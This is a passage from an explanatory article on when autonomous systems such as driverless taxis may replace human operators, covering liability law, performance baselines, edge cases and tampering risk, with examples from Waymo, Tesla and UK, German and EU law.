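# When an autonomous system may replace a human operator: liability, proven performance, known edge cases and security against tampering

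## What does it mean to replace a human operator, and what are the four criteria?

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a whole operating task under set conditions without a person supervising each action. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Engineers are also developing spacecraft that grasp orbital debris and drones that inspect mines. Where people now do such work, the machine replaces a human operator, meaning the driver, pilot or physician who would otherwise perform the task and be responsible for it.

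Many of the conditions that regulators, engineers and lawyers have proposed for handing a safety-critical job to a machine fall under four criteria. Someone must accept liability for the harm the machine causes. Its developers must show, with a stated level of confidence, that it performs at least as well as a capable human. They must deal with the situations they know it handles badly. And the machine must be no easier to compromise than the person it replaces.

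### Advising, acting under supervision and acting alone

Much of the automation now in use helps an operator without replacing one. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a spectrum from machines that recommend actions for a person to carry out to machines to which people delegate both the decision and the action. DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), is at the advisory end. It collects vital signs, symptoms and other details from a patient, then applies rules that clinicians wrote to list possible diagnoses, tests and treatments for the clinician, who makes the decision.

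A machine replaces the operator only when it acts alone. Supervised action falls between advice and full delegation: the machine steers the car or flies the aircraft while a person watches and must step in when needed.

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for these arrangements, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of engineers, and its scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The levels that matter most here are these:

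- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and does the rest of the driving.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- At Level 4 the system does all the driving in certain conditions and also brings the car to safety by itself when it cannot go on.

Level 2 is therefore supervised action, although the monotony of watching wears down the driver's attention, and Level 4 is replacement. Level 3 fits neither description well, because nobody supervises each action but the system still depends on a person in the driver's seat. Advice is not on the scale because a system that only warns or informs does not change the driver's role.

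SAE defines each level by the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". By the same logic, a driver asleep behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is still the operator. Whether a system has replaced the operator therefore depends on who has the duty to act.

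The machine also doesn't take over all of the operator's work. SAE's "dynamic driving task" covers steering, braking, watching for hazards and planning manoeuvres, but not deciding whether, when and where to travel. In a driverless fleet, staff still check that each car is fit for service, send it out, and deal with the police and emergency crews, and their mistakes can hurt someone. The joint ISO edition of the *Taxonomy* lists these jobs under "fleet operations".

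Removing the driver also changes the engineering. Burton and colleagues point out that a driver can switch off an assistance system when a component fails. Without a driver, the components must be more reliable, and the designers must specify what the car should do in every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

### Operating domain, fallback, human baseline and safety case

The operating domain, which engineers call the "operational design domain", is the set of stated conditions in which the system may work, such as place, weather, case type or patient group. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, one feature for traffic jams on freeways and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. For a prescribing system, the domain would list drugs, conditions and kinds of patient. A Level 5 car, which does not exist yet, would have no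 such limits.

Fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue safely, because something has broken or it has reached the edge of its domain. The ISO edition gives the example of a Level 4 car that has a failure in a city centre. The car turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A Level 3 car may only have to keep driving for several seconds while the person takes over. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system that drives well may be unable to stop safely in some of the places where it might have to. The safe outcome also depends on the job. A car can stop at the roadside, but a mine-inspection drone in one of the projects that Farrell and colleagues review has to retrace its path and land when it loses its signal. A prescribing system could pass the patient to a doctor.

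The human baseline is the measured rate of harm or error among comparable people working under matching conditions. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with some 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places over the same period. Establishing this baseline took work because people leave around half of all crashes unreported, whereas the driverless companies had to log even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers therefore kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 public-road crashes, across all companies, in which the automation was engaged. Without this step, the automated cars would have looked worse than they were. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that remained,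 64 happened without a person supervising. The other 25 happened with a supervisor, which is a different arrangement.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry requires the argument to show that the system "is safe", while the *safety case* (2023) definition from BSI, Britain's standards body, says "acceptably safe". BSI's wording makes it clearer that some risk always remains and that somebody has to judge how much is tolerable. Because a safety case depends on that judgement, it is open to challenge in a way that a certificate is not. The challenge can be serious for autonomous systems, since how to assure them "remains unresolved", according to Farrell and colleagues.

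### The four criteria

| Criterion | Question | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted liability | Who pays when the system injures someone? | A law, contract or insurance policy that names the payer, with enough money behind it |
| Proven performance | Does the system do the job at least as well as a capable human? | Rates of harm or error set against a human baseline, with a confidence level |
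| Known edge cases | What happens in situations the system handles badly? | A list of those situations and, for each, a repair, an exclusion from the operating domain or a tested fallback |
| Security against tampering | Is the system easier to turn against its duty than a person? | Attempts by skilled attackers, an account of what one successful attack could reach, and a comparison with the ways people go wrong |

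Accepted liability means that a binding undertaking or legal rule requires a named party to pay for harm the system causes. Burton and colleagues distinguish a "liability gap", in which victims bear their own losses, from a "responsibility gap", in which nobody had enough control over the machine's decision to deserve moral blame for it. A company that pays every claim closes the liability gap but may leave the responsibility gap unchanged.

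Proven performance requires evidence as well as quality. A machine might drive better than any living person and still fail this criterion because nobody has enough data to show it. The confidence level describes how reliable the method of estimating performance is. At 95%, the most common choice, the method would give an interval containing the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study.

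An edge case is a rare situation in which the system behaves worse than usual, and it is "known" once the developer has identified it. The criterion covers only known cases because nobody can list them all. City streets are too varied to specify in full, and machine-learning software can behave differently because of changes that no person would notice. Burton and colleagues give the example of two consecutive video frames that look the same to a human eye. A classifier gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in the first frame, but only 26% in the second, where it rates "road sign" as more likely.

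Compromising an operator means causing it, from outside or inside, to act against its duty. People can also be compromised, through bribes, threats and deception, so the fourth criterion compares the machine with a human operator rather than requiring it to be impossible to break into.

### Why none of the criteria implies another

All four criteria are necessary because a system can meet any three and still fail the fourth. Four hypothetical systems, each failing a different criterion, illustrate this.

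The first hypothetical case is a driverless shuttle in a retirement town. Over many years it has injured fewer people than the local bus drivers did, it parks itself in fog, and hired attackers have failed to take control of it. But the company that runs it has no assets or insurance, and injured people have no legal claim against the manufacturer, so a pedestrian whose hip it breaks has to pay the hospital bill herself.

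Suppose a hospital installs a machine that sets doses of a blood thinner. An insurer covers every claim, and the machine is well protected against intruders. It handles patients with kidney failure badly, so it refers them to a doctor. With all other patients, it makes twice as many errors as the hospital's pharmacists. The insurance compensates the patients but doesn't reduce the number of errors.

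An automated cargo aircraft is fully insured, has good security and has fewer accidents per flight than human crews. Its developer has discovered that it misjudges its height above snow-covered runways. The airline flies it on winter routes anyway because its average accident rate is still lower than that of human crews.

The last system is a fleet of driverless lorries with a spotless record, ample insurance and a tested fallback for each known weakness. Every lorry accepts software updates signed with the same digital key, and a dozen contractors hold copies. Nobody has stolen the key so far. An attacker who bribes one contractor can take control of the whole fleet, rather than the single lorry a bribed human driver could hand over.

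There is good reason to ask for separate evidence on edge cases and security, even where the overall figures look excellent. A critic could call the aircraft and the lorries failures of performance, since a full count of harm would include the harm from snowy runways and stolen keys. But an actual record includes only the weather that occurred and the attacks that somebody tried, so it can easily miss a rare event with enormous losses.

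The criteria are logically independent, but in practice they affect one another. An insurer will probably want crash data before it writes a policy, and a developer that must pay for accidents on snowy runways has a motive to prevent them, though that motive is not evidence that it has done so.

### Where the criteria come from

All four criteria appear in some form in the 2017 report of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The federal transport minister appointed the commission in 2016, and Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it. Its members, who included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, agreed on twenty rules. Under rule 2, licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", a condition that later writers call positive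 risk balance. Rules 10 and 11 move accountability from the motorist to manufacturers and operators, and apply the principles of product liability. Rule 5 lists limiting vehicles to traffic environments they can manage as one way to avoid critical situations. Under rule 19, a car should reach a safe condition unaided in an emergency, and rule 14 deals with attacks.

The commission's rules match the four criteria only loosely in places. Rule 14 permits automated driving only so far as conceivable attacks would not "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport", which is a test of public trust, not a comparison with human drivers. On liability, the commission drew on the example of airbags, where a manufacturer that has done everything one could reasonably expect is not liable for a death caused by a faulty airbag. Applied to driverless cars, that reasoning could leave a victim's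 family with nothing from the manufacturer, and accepted liability would then have to come from another source, such as compulsory insurance. The commission also insisted that automated functions be "statistically safer than human drivers" but did not specify how much safer, or which methods would give reliable confidence.

The rest comes from older disciplines. Safety engineers developed the safety case and the habit of planning for failure. Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for defects in what they sell. Computer security specialists assume an intelligent opponent, which accident statistics don't account for.

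The four criteria combine ideas from this material rather than following any one author, and the list could reasonably be drawn differently. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The January draft required the level of a "competent and careful human driver" and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Liability is not among the six headings under which the US road safety agency NHTSA summarised the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some writers want a longer list. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk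 Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), for example, adds fairness to vulnerable groups and conformity with industry standards. A strict utilitarian might want a shorter list, and would put machines on the road before they match human drivers if that saved more lives in the long run.

### One task, one domain

The criteria can be applied only to a specific use of a system in specific conditions, not to "AI" in general. The Ministry of Defence defines a safety case in terms of "a given application in a given operating environment". SAE assigns its levels to the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. The European Commission took the same approach when it amended its rules for driverless vehicles in 2026, defining automated valet parking as a feature for parking within an operational design domain.

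Results for one place need not hold in another. Using the same method of counting, IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. Developers can partly address this by keeping the domain small. According to Burton and colleagues, developers of Level 4 cars confine them to mapped areas for which they hold test data, and accept a less useful product in exchange. A developer who took this too far could pass every criterion with a shuttle that drives slowly along an empty private road. The criteria concern safety, not usefulness, so they would rightly allow this, but the approval would be worth very little beyond that road.

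The statement should also include the software version, because a car that has changed since its trial is not quite the car that passed. The Ethics Commission noted that cars that keep learning after sale would gradually diverge, and it wanted such learning kept away from safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that it met the safety requirements. Likewise, a company that takes a proven taxi service to a snowier city needs a new human baseline and a new search for edge cases, and it should check whether its insurance policy covers the new streets.

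## Who must answer for the harm once no human is at the controls?

After an ordinary car crash, lawyers first ask whether the drivers acted as a careful person would have. A driverless taxi has no driver whose conduct they can judge. The companies that built, run and insure it may each have grounds to think another should pay, and a pedestrian it injured faces hospital bills while that is unsettled.

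### What happens to each kind of liability

Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. When there is no driver, the injured person has to show that someone else was careless earlier, perhaps an engineer who set a braking threshold or a technician who skipped an inspection. Proving this may take source code and expert witnesses that few victims can afford.

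Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, in many countries without proof that anyone was careless. This matters much more once the product does the driving, but a crash alone does not prove a defect. Even if an autonomous car crashes only a fifth as often as human drivers do, a court would have to decide whether it was defective when it misread a cyclist and crashed.

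Strict liability makes a designated party pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Removing the driver hardly affects this rule, because the victim never had to prove anything about the driver's conduct.

Criminal responsibility exposes a person to punishment for forbidden conduct, usually only if they acted with a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. It is the hardest form of responsibility to apply when no human is driving. A car cannot be punished, and if it kills a pedestrian, the programmers who wrote its software neither meant to kill her nor knew that she would be there.

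### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Compensating victims is easier than assigning blame, because anyone with money can pay, even if they were not at fault. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the difficulty of assigning blame the "responsibility gap". He started from the common view that people are to blame only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from data may behave in ways its makers could neither predict nor prevent, and its user has even less influence over it.

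There is a persuasive case that a company that hurries a barely tested car on to the streets must answer for the harm it does, because the company chose to release a machine it could not fully predict. The case is much weaker against a company whose cars, after years of careful trials, injure far fewer people than human drivers do. That company took a reasonable risk, and its engineers may deserve no blame for the injuries that remain. Perhaps nobody needs to answer for those injuries, and more of the deaths on the roads will simply be accidents. Bereaved families may find that hard to accept, though, and prosecutors who want a culprit may settle on the wrong one.

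The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the danger that a person near the machine takes the blame for harm they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly fits the description. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. US crash investigators found that the software had kept changing its classification of her, that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three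 years' probation. Hers was the only conviction, but she is an imperfect example of Elish's idea because she was partly to blame.

Supervised services keep a human driver responsible by design. In September 2026, Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in 15 cars, each with a licensed driver. The driver remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives, according to The Next Web's *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May* (2026). Because the driver still has the duty to act, these cars have not replaced the operator, however well they drive.

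### Whom the law names

Legislators have mostly named a responsible party in advance, but they have not all chosen the same one. The main regimes on 5 December 2026 were as follows.

| Law | Who answers, and for what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | The insurer compensates people whom the car injures | In force since April 2021 |
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company answers to the government for how the car drives | Partly in force, with the rest due in the second half of 2027 |
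| Germany, road traffic act | The vehicle's keeper compensates victims, through compulsory insurance | In force, with Level 3 rules from 2017 and Level 4 rules from 2021 |
| California, notices of noncompliance | The manufacturer answers to the regulator for traffic violations | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| EU, Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer compensates people whom a defective product harms | Applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 |

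Britain has separated compensation from punishment. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer must pay when an insured car that is driving itself causes an accident. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, although the payment shrinks if the victim helped to cause the accident. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The tort scholar James Goudkamp calls this strict liability for insurers combined with a right to bring secondary claims. The scheme spares the victim from waiting while the insurer and the manufacturer dispute whether the software was at fault.

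If the policyholder altered the software in a way the policy prohibits, or failed to install an update they knew to be safety-critical, the insurer still pays injured third parties but can then recover the money from the policyholder. The Act applies only when the car needs no human monitoring, so it would not cover a crash in which a safety driver in London was supervising the software.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company answerable to the government for each authorised vehicle. This "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and it must be of good repute and good financial standing. Where nobody in the car is in charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey. The government can fine these companies, suspend a vehicle's authorisation,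 or order a company to compensate road users, who can then recover the money as a debt.

A person who sits at the wheel while an authorised car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". The Act gives that person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. They can still commit an offence by being drunk, leaving the car where it should not be or failing to pay a toll. They also lose the immunity if the car asks them to take over and they have not done so when the allotted time runs out. The drafters seem to have anticipated the crumple zone, since the car must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the person keeps the immunity.

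The Act avoids the problem of guilty minds by punishing deception of the regulator. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The individual it nominated as responsible for that information can also be guilty, as can a senior manager who connived in the offence. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. This seems a sensible place to put criminal responsibility, because executives have far more control over what a safety report contains than over what a neural network does at a junction.

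Most of these provisions have yet to take effect. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Department for Transport did not open its consultation on the safety standard that cars must meet, *Automated vehicles* (2026), until June. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). They allow trials without a safety driver, but by September no company had completed even the first stage of the process in London, according to The Next Web.

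Germany kept its old rule that the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is strictly liable for the harm it does and must carry insurance. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) concluded in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that this leaves no gap in the protection of accident victims. It thought the main unsolved problem was how insurers and manufacturers should divide the cost of compensation.

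A person in the driving seat is more exposed to liability in Germany than a British user-in-charge would be. Under Germany's road traffic act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), anyone who activates a Level 3 system is still the driver. They may look away from the road, but must take over at once if the system signals them to, or if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer hold. A driver reading email could therefore be at fault for missing something that the system also failed to detect.

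Level 4 vehicles in Germany have no driver, but each has a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and the vehicle must not follow an instruction that would endanger people. These protections are useful, but the supervisor has to judge a manoeuvre from data the vehicle supplies, and would be the human closest to the decision if the vehicle crashed.

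California's notices of noncompliance address the much smaller problem that police who stop a driverless car have nobody to ticket. An officer can now send a notice to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice carries no fine, and Wheelfront, a motoring site, called the change only a partial correction. That is a fair criticism of the notices, but the California DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, territory, speed or operating weather when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Losing half its cars would probably hurt a taxi company more than a large number of traffic fines. Neither measure compensates anyone, so an injured Californian still has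 to bring an ordinary lawsuit or settle.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers far more than cars, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It counts software, including AI, as a product, which was previously in doubt. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product through updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and the 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market, so most cars on European roads will remain outside the directive for years.

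The directive still requires somebody to bring a claim and the product to be defective. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. An edge case that nobody could have discovered might then leave the victim with no claim against the manufacturer. In Germany the keeper's insurer would normally still have to pay, which is a considerable advantage of naming a payer who is liable regardless of defects.

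### A promise to pay and a jury that made Tesla pay

In 2022, without waiting for a court ruling, Mercedes-Benz told journalists that it would accept legal responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was driving. The promise was limited, because Drive Pilot first went on sale for slow traffic on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, and the motorist still had to take over when asked.

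The promise now has little to apply to. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had German approval for Level 3 systems, but announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the reasons were high system costs and low demand. Neither reason concerns crashes, so the withdrawals are not evidence that the promise had proved expensive. But few people bought the systems, which worked in slow traffic, so they can't have tested the promise very hard.

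Tesla's Autopilot is a supervised system, and the company has maintained that the driver is responsible. The leading test of that position comes from an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

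In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla was to pay $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

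The case is pending before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Several outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the figures above, that cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

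The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury considered the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. That seems a weak reason by itself, because the jury already accounted for McGee's larger share of the blame when it put Tesla's at 33%. Whether Tesla deserves punishment depends on its own conduct, which the foundation addresses in its other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

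Benavides' family had to persuade a jury that a supervised system was partly to blame for an inattentive driver's crash, and more than seven years after her death the damages are still in dispute. Under a rule like Britain's for self-driving cars, the insurer would have been liable from the start. The verdict shows that keeping a human in the driver's seat does not reliably protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

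### Does accepting liability show that a machine is safe?

A company's willingness to pay for crashes may be evidence that its machine is safe, though it does not prove it. Suppose an injury crash costs $500,000 on average. A fleet with ten such crashes a year will cost its owner $5 million, and one with a hundred will cost $50 million, so the owner of the more dangerous fleet has more reason to avoid promising to pay. Once a company has made a binding promise, every crash it prevents saves it money, which gives it a motive to look for faults that no regulator has noticed.

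Even for ordinary crashes, the argument has limits. A promise to accept liability shows what the company believes about its machine, and the company may be wrong. The company may also have made the promise affordable by restricting the conditions in which the machine drives, as Mercedes did with slow motorway traffic. The promise is then little evidence of how the machine would handle a city. A rich company might simply treat the payments as a marketing cost. And a promise to journalists doesn't amount to accepting liability unless somebody can enforce it.

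Catastrophes raise a more serious difficulty, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Take a company with $1 billion in assets whose fleet has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. But the company's own expected loss is only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, and the remaining $90 million falls on victims or taxpayers. More generally, if a company with assets A has a probability p of causing harm H, it expects to pay

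p × min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller.

Now suppose that a backup system costing $30 million would remove the danger completely. It would be worth buying for society, which would avoid an expected loss of $100 million, but not for a company that cares only about its own balance sheet, which would save only $10 million. The company wouldn't gain anything from halving the size of the disaster either, since $5 billion of harm would still bankrupt it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

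Single crashes rarely cost anywhere near that much. This imaginary company could pay even the $243 million Tesla verdict. To reach $10 billion, a fleet would probably need a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many copies of a system fail together, such as a bad software update that reaches every car overnight. Human drivers don't fail in this way, so replacing them makes the problem worse. A company can sincerely accept liability and pay every ordinary claim on time, yet still have far too little reason to guard against the worst case.

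Compulsory insurance is the most familiar remedy. If the company had to insure the full $10 billion, a premium that just covered the risk would be $100 million. The company would then be willing to spend $30 million on the backup system, provided that the insurer could check that it worked and would cut the premium accordingly. But insurers set premiums largely from past claims, and there are no past claims for a new kind of disaster.

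The amount of cover also matters, and existing minimums are tiny compared with the potential damage. Thirty-eight US states regulate liability cover for autonomous vehicles, and the minimum ranges from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). A $5 million policy would pay for 0.05% of the $10 billion disaster and would barely change the incentives of a company that already has $1 billion to lose. Britain's 2018 Act protects injured people better because it caps the insurer's liability only for property damage.

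Another option is to require minimum capital. If the company had to hold $5 billion, its expected loss would rise to $50 million and the backup system would be worth buying. At $10 billion, the company would bear the whole risk. The drawback is that only very large companies could enter the market, even if a small rival had a better machine. The requirement of "good financial standing" in Britain's 2024 Act could become such a rule, depending on how strictly ministers define it.

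Companies could also pool their resources, as American nuclear operators already do. Each operator buys private insurance for its own plant, and if an accident at any plant exceeds that cover, all of them contribute to the excess. A similar fund for driverless fleets could pay for a disaster that would bankrupt any single member. It would also give companies a reason to watch one another's safety practices. But a careless member would pay only part of the cost of its carelessness, so contributions would need to rise with each member's risk, which somebody would have to measure.

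Insurance and compensation funds do more to help victims than to prevent harm. A large enough fund would pay for the harm caused by a bad software update, but preventing the update requires someone who can detect the danger beforehand. This is a good reason to require evidence about performance, edge cases and security even from a company with ample money and generous insurance.

### What insurers charged in 2026

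Insurers' prices could be more informative than manufacturers' promises, because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money. Insurers' claims records are also evidence of how safely driverless cars drive. By October 2026 several insurers had begun to offer prices or policies for autonomous machines, and PYMNTS collected examples.

Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, is on. The discount doesn't show that the system halves the risk, because people may switch it on mostly on easy roads, where they would have had fewer crashes anyway, and an insurer might accept thin profits for a while to attract customers and collect data. More importantly, a person supervises the system on these miles, so Lemonade is pricing the two together, and we can't infer from the discount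 what either would cost to insure alone.

Waymo's arrangement comes closer to replacing the human operator. Allianz Partners agreed to provide both fleet insurance and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich. The combination suits a driverless service because the same crash may lead to a claim against the fleet and a claim that the product was defective. Having one insurer for both policies should leave less room for the dispute between insurers and manufacturers that worries German researchers. The deal shows that a major insurer will take on the risk, but we would need to know the premium to judge how large Allianz thinks the risk is.

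Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire, a Japanese insurer, planned to launch a policy for AI robots in November with premiums about 20% above those for conventional industrial cover. The policy also pays for repairs and for replacement workers or substitute robots, so part of the extra cost could reflect broader cover rather than the robots' autonomy. China's CPIC sells cover for humanoid robots by the day, week or month, which suits machines that businesses hire for short jobs.

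The market price of insurance is a useful measure only of the risks that the policy covers. An insurer with a $5 million limit has good reason to study ordinary collisions carefully but almost none to study a $10 billion failure, since it would pay no more than $5 million. Insurance can therefore recreate the limited-assets problem in the insurer.

### Can refusing a better machine be negligent?

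So far the machine's owner has been the one who must answer for harm. If machines become clearly safer than people, a victim might instead complain that a human did the job. For example, if a doctor misses an early cancer that an available AI system would probably have found, the patient might argue that the doctor was negligent not to use it.

Courts have sometimes penalised people for ignoring new safety equipment. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable after barges sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radio receivers and so missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In the Tesla appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urges the court not to impose a similar duty to adopt non-standard vehicle features. A duty to use an autonomous system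 would go further than a duty to carry a radio, because the system would replace the captain rather than just provide information.

The legal scholar Amelie Sophie Berz argues in *From Optional to Obligatory*, on Oxford Law Blogs, that better average results are not enough to create a duty to use a machine under English law. A court deciding whether someone was negligent weighs the size of the risk, the gravity of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of the person's activity. A doctor may be unable to estimate the risk of relying on the machine, because the developer may have tested it on patients unlike the doctor's own. The doctor would also have to compare the machine with their own judgement, which varies from doctor to doctor.

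Suppose the average radiologist finds 85 of every 100 tumours and the machine finds 90. A radiologist who finds 93 would do worse by deferring to the machine. One who finds 80 would do better, but may have no reliable way of knowing that the machine is more accurate than they are. Berz thinks a duty to use the machine would usually require more information about its training data, its limitations and the reasons for its results. That is persuasive for a doctor working alone, but less so for a large hospital, which could test the machine on its own past cases and measure its staff's accuracy at the same time.

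In *Machine Performance and Human Failure*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Horst Eidenmüller, a professor of commercial law at Oxford, also considers whether the law should hold humans to the machine's standard, as a matter of social policy. If the aim is to maximise economic welfare, it should, because liability would then push people out of jobs that machines do more safely. Eidenmüller accepts that technology has long raised the standard of care in medicine. But if courts demanded superhuman performance of everyone, driving a car or even going for a walk would become too legally risky. If individual liberty comes before total welfare, the law can reasonably expect more of machines than of people.

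The appeal to liberty is stronger for some activities than for others. People who drive for pleasure lose something of their own when a machine takes over, although the cyclist they might hit has an interest too. A surgeon has no comparable claim to keep operating by hand if patients do worse as a result. In medicine, Berz gives the strongest reasons for hesitation, and those reasons weaken as hospitals collect better evidence.

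Strict liability for machines can also discourage hospitals from adopting safer ones, which strengthens the case for some duty to use them. Eidenmüller proposes strict malpractice liability for the owners of machines that take over the crucial parts of medical care. Consider a hospital whose doctors make 20 harmful errors a year, of which five are negligent, and a machine that would make ten. The hospital pays for only the five negligent errors if it keeps its doctors, but for all ten errors if it buys the machine. Assuming that each error costs the same, the machine would double its bill, so the hospital might keep its doctors even though patients would suffer more injuries. Lawmakers could correct this by making hospitals pay for all harmful errors, human or mechanical, or by treating the refusal to use a proven machine as negligence.

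English law already has a way to develop a duty to use the machine gradually. As Berz notes, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts their actions. While respectable doctors still work without the machine, a patient who sues over its absence will probably lose. That could change once professional practice changes, or once a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommends the machine for particular cases. NICE can examine far more data than a single clinic, and it can limit its advice to patients for whom the evidence is good. Taxi companies and hospitals are likely to face such a duty long before private motorists do, since they can compare people and machines using their own records and would find it hard to claim they did not know the result.

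## Which human performance should the machine have to match?

A taxi company that compares its machine with its drivers has to decide whether to count all of them, including any who drink before driving, or only those it would hire again. Copies of one driving program have much the same ability, but people vary widely, so a machine can be safer than human drivers on average and still be worse than most of them.

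### From the average driver to the examiner

The average usually means the mean, which is total harm divided by total miles, flights or patients. The median operator is the one in the middle of a ranking from best to worst. A stricter benchmark excludes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. An expert, such as a driving instructor or a senior surgeon, is an even stricter benchmark.

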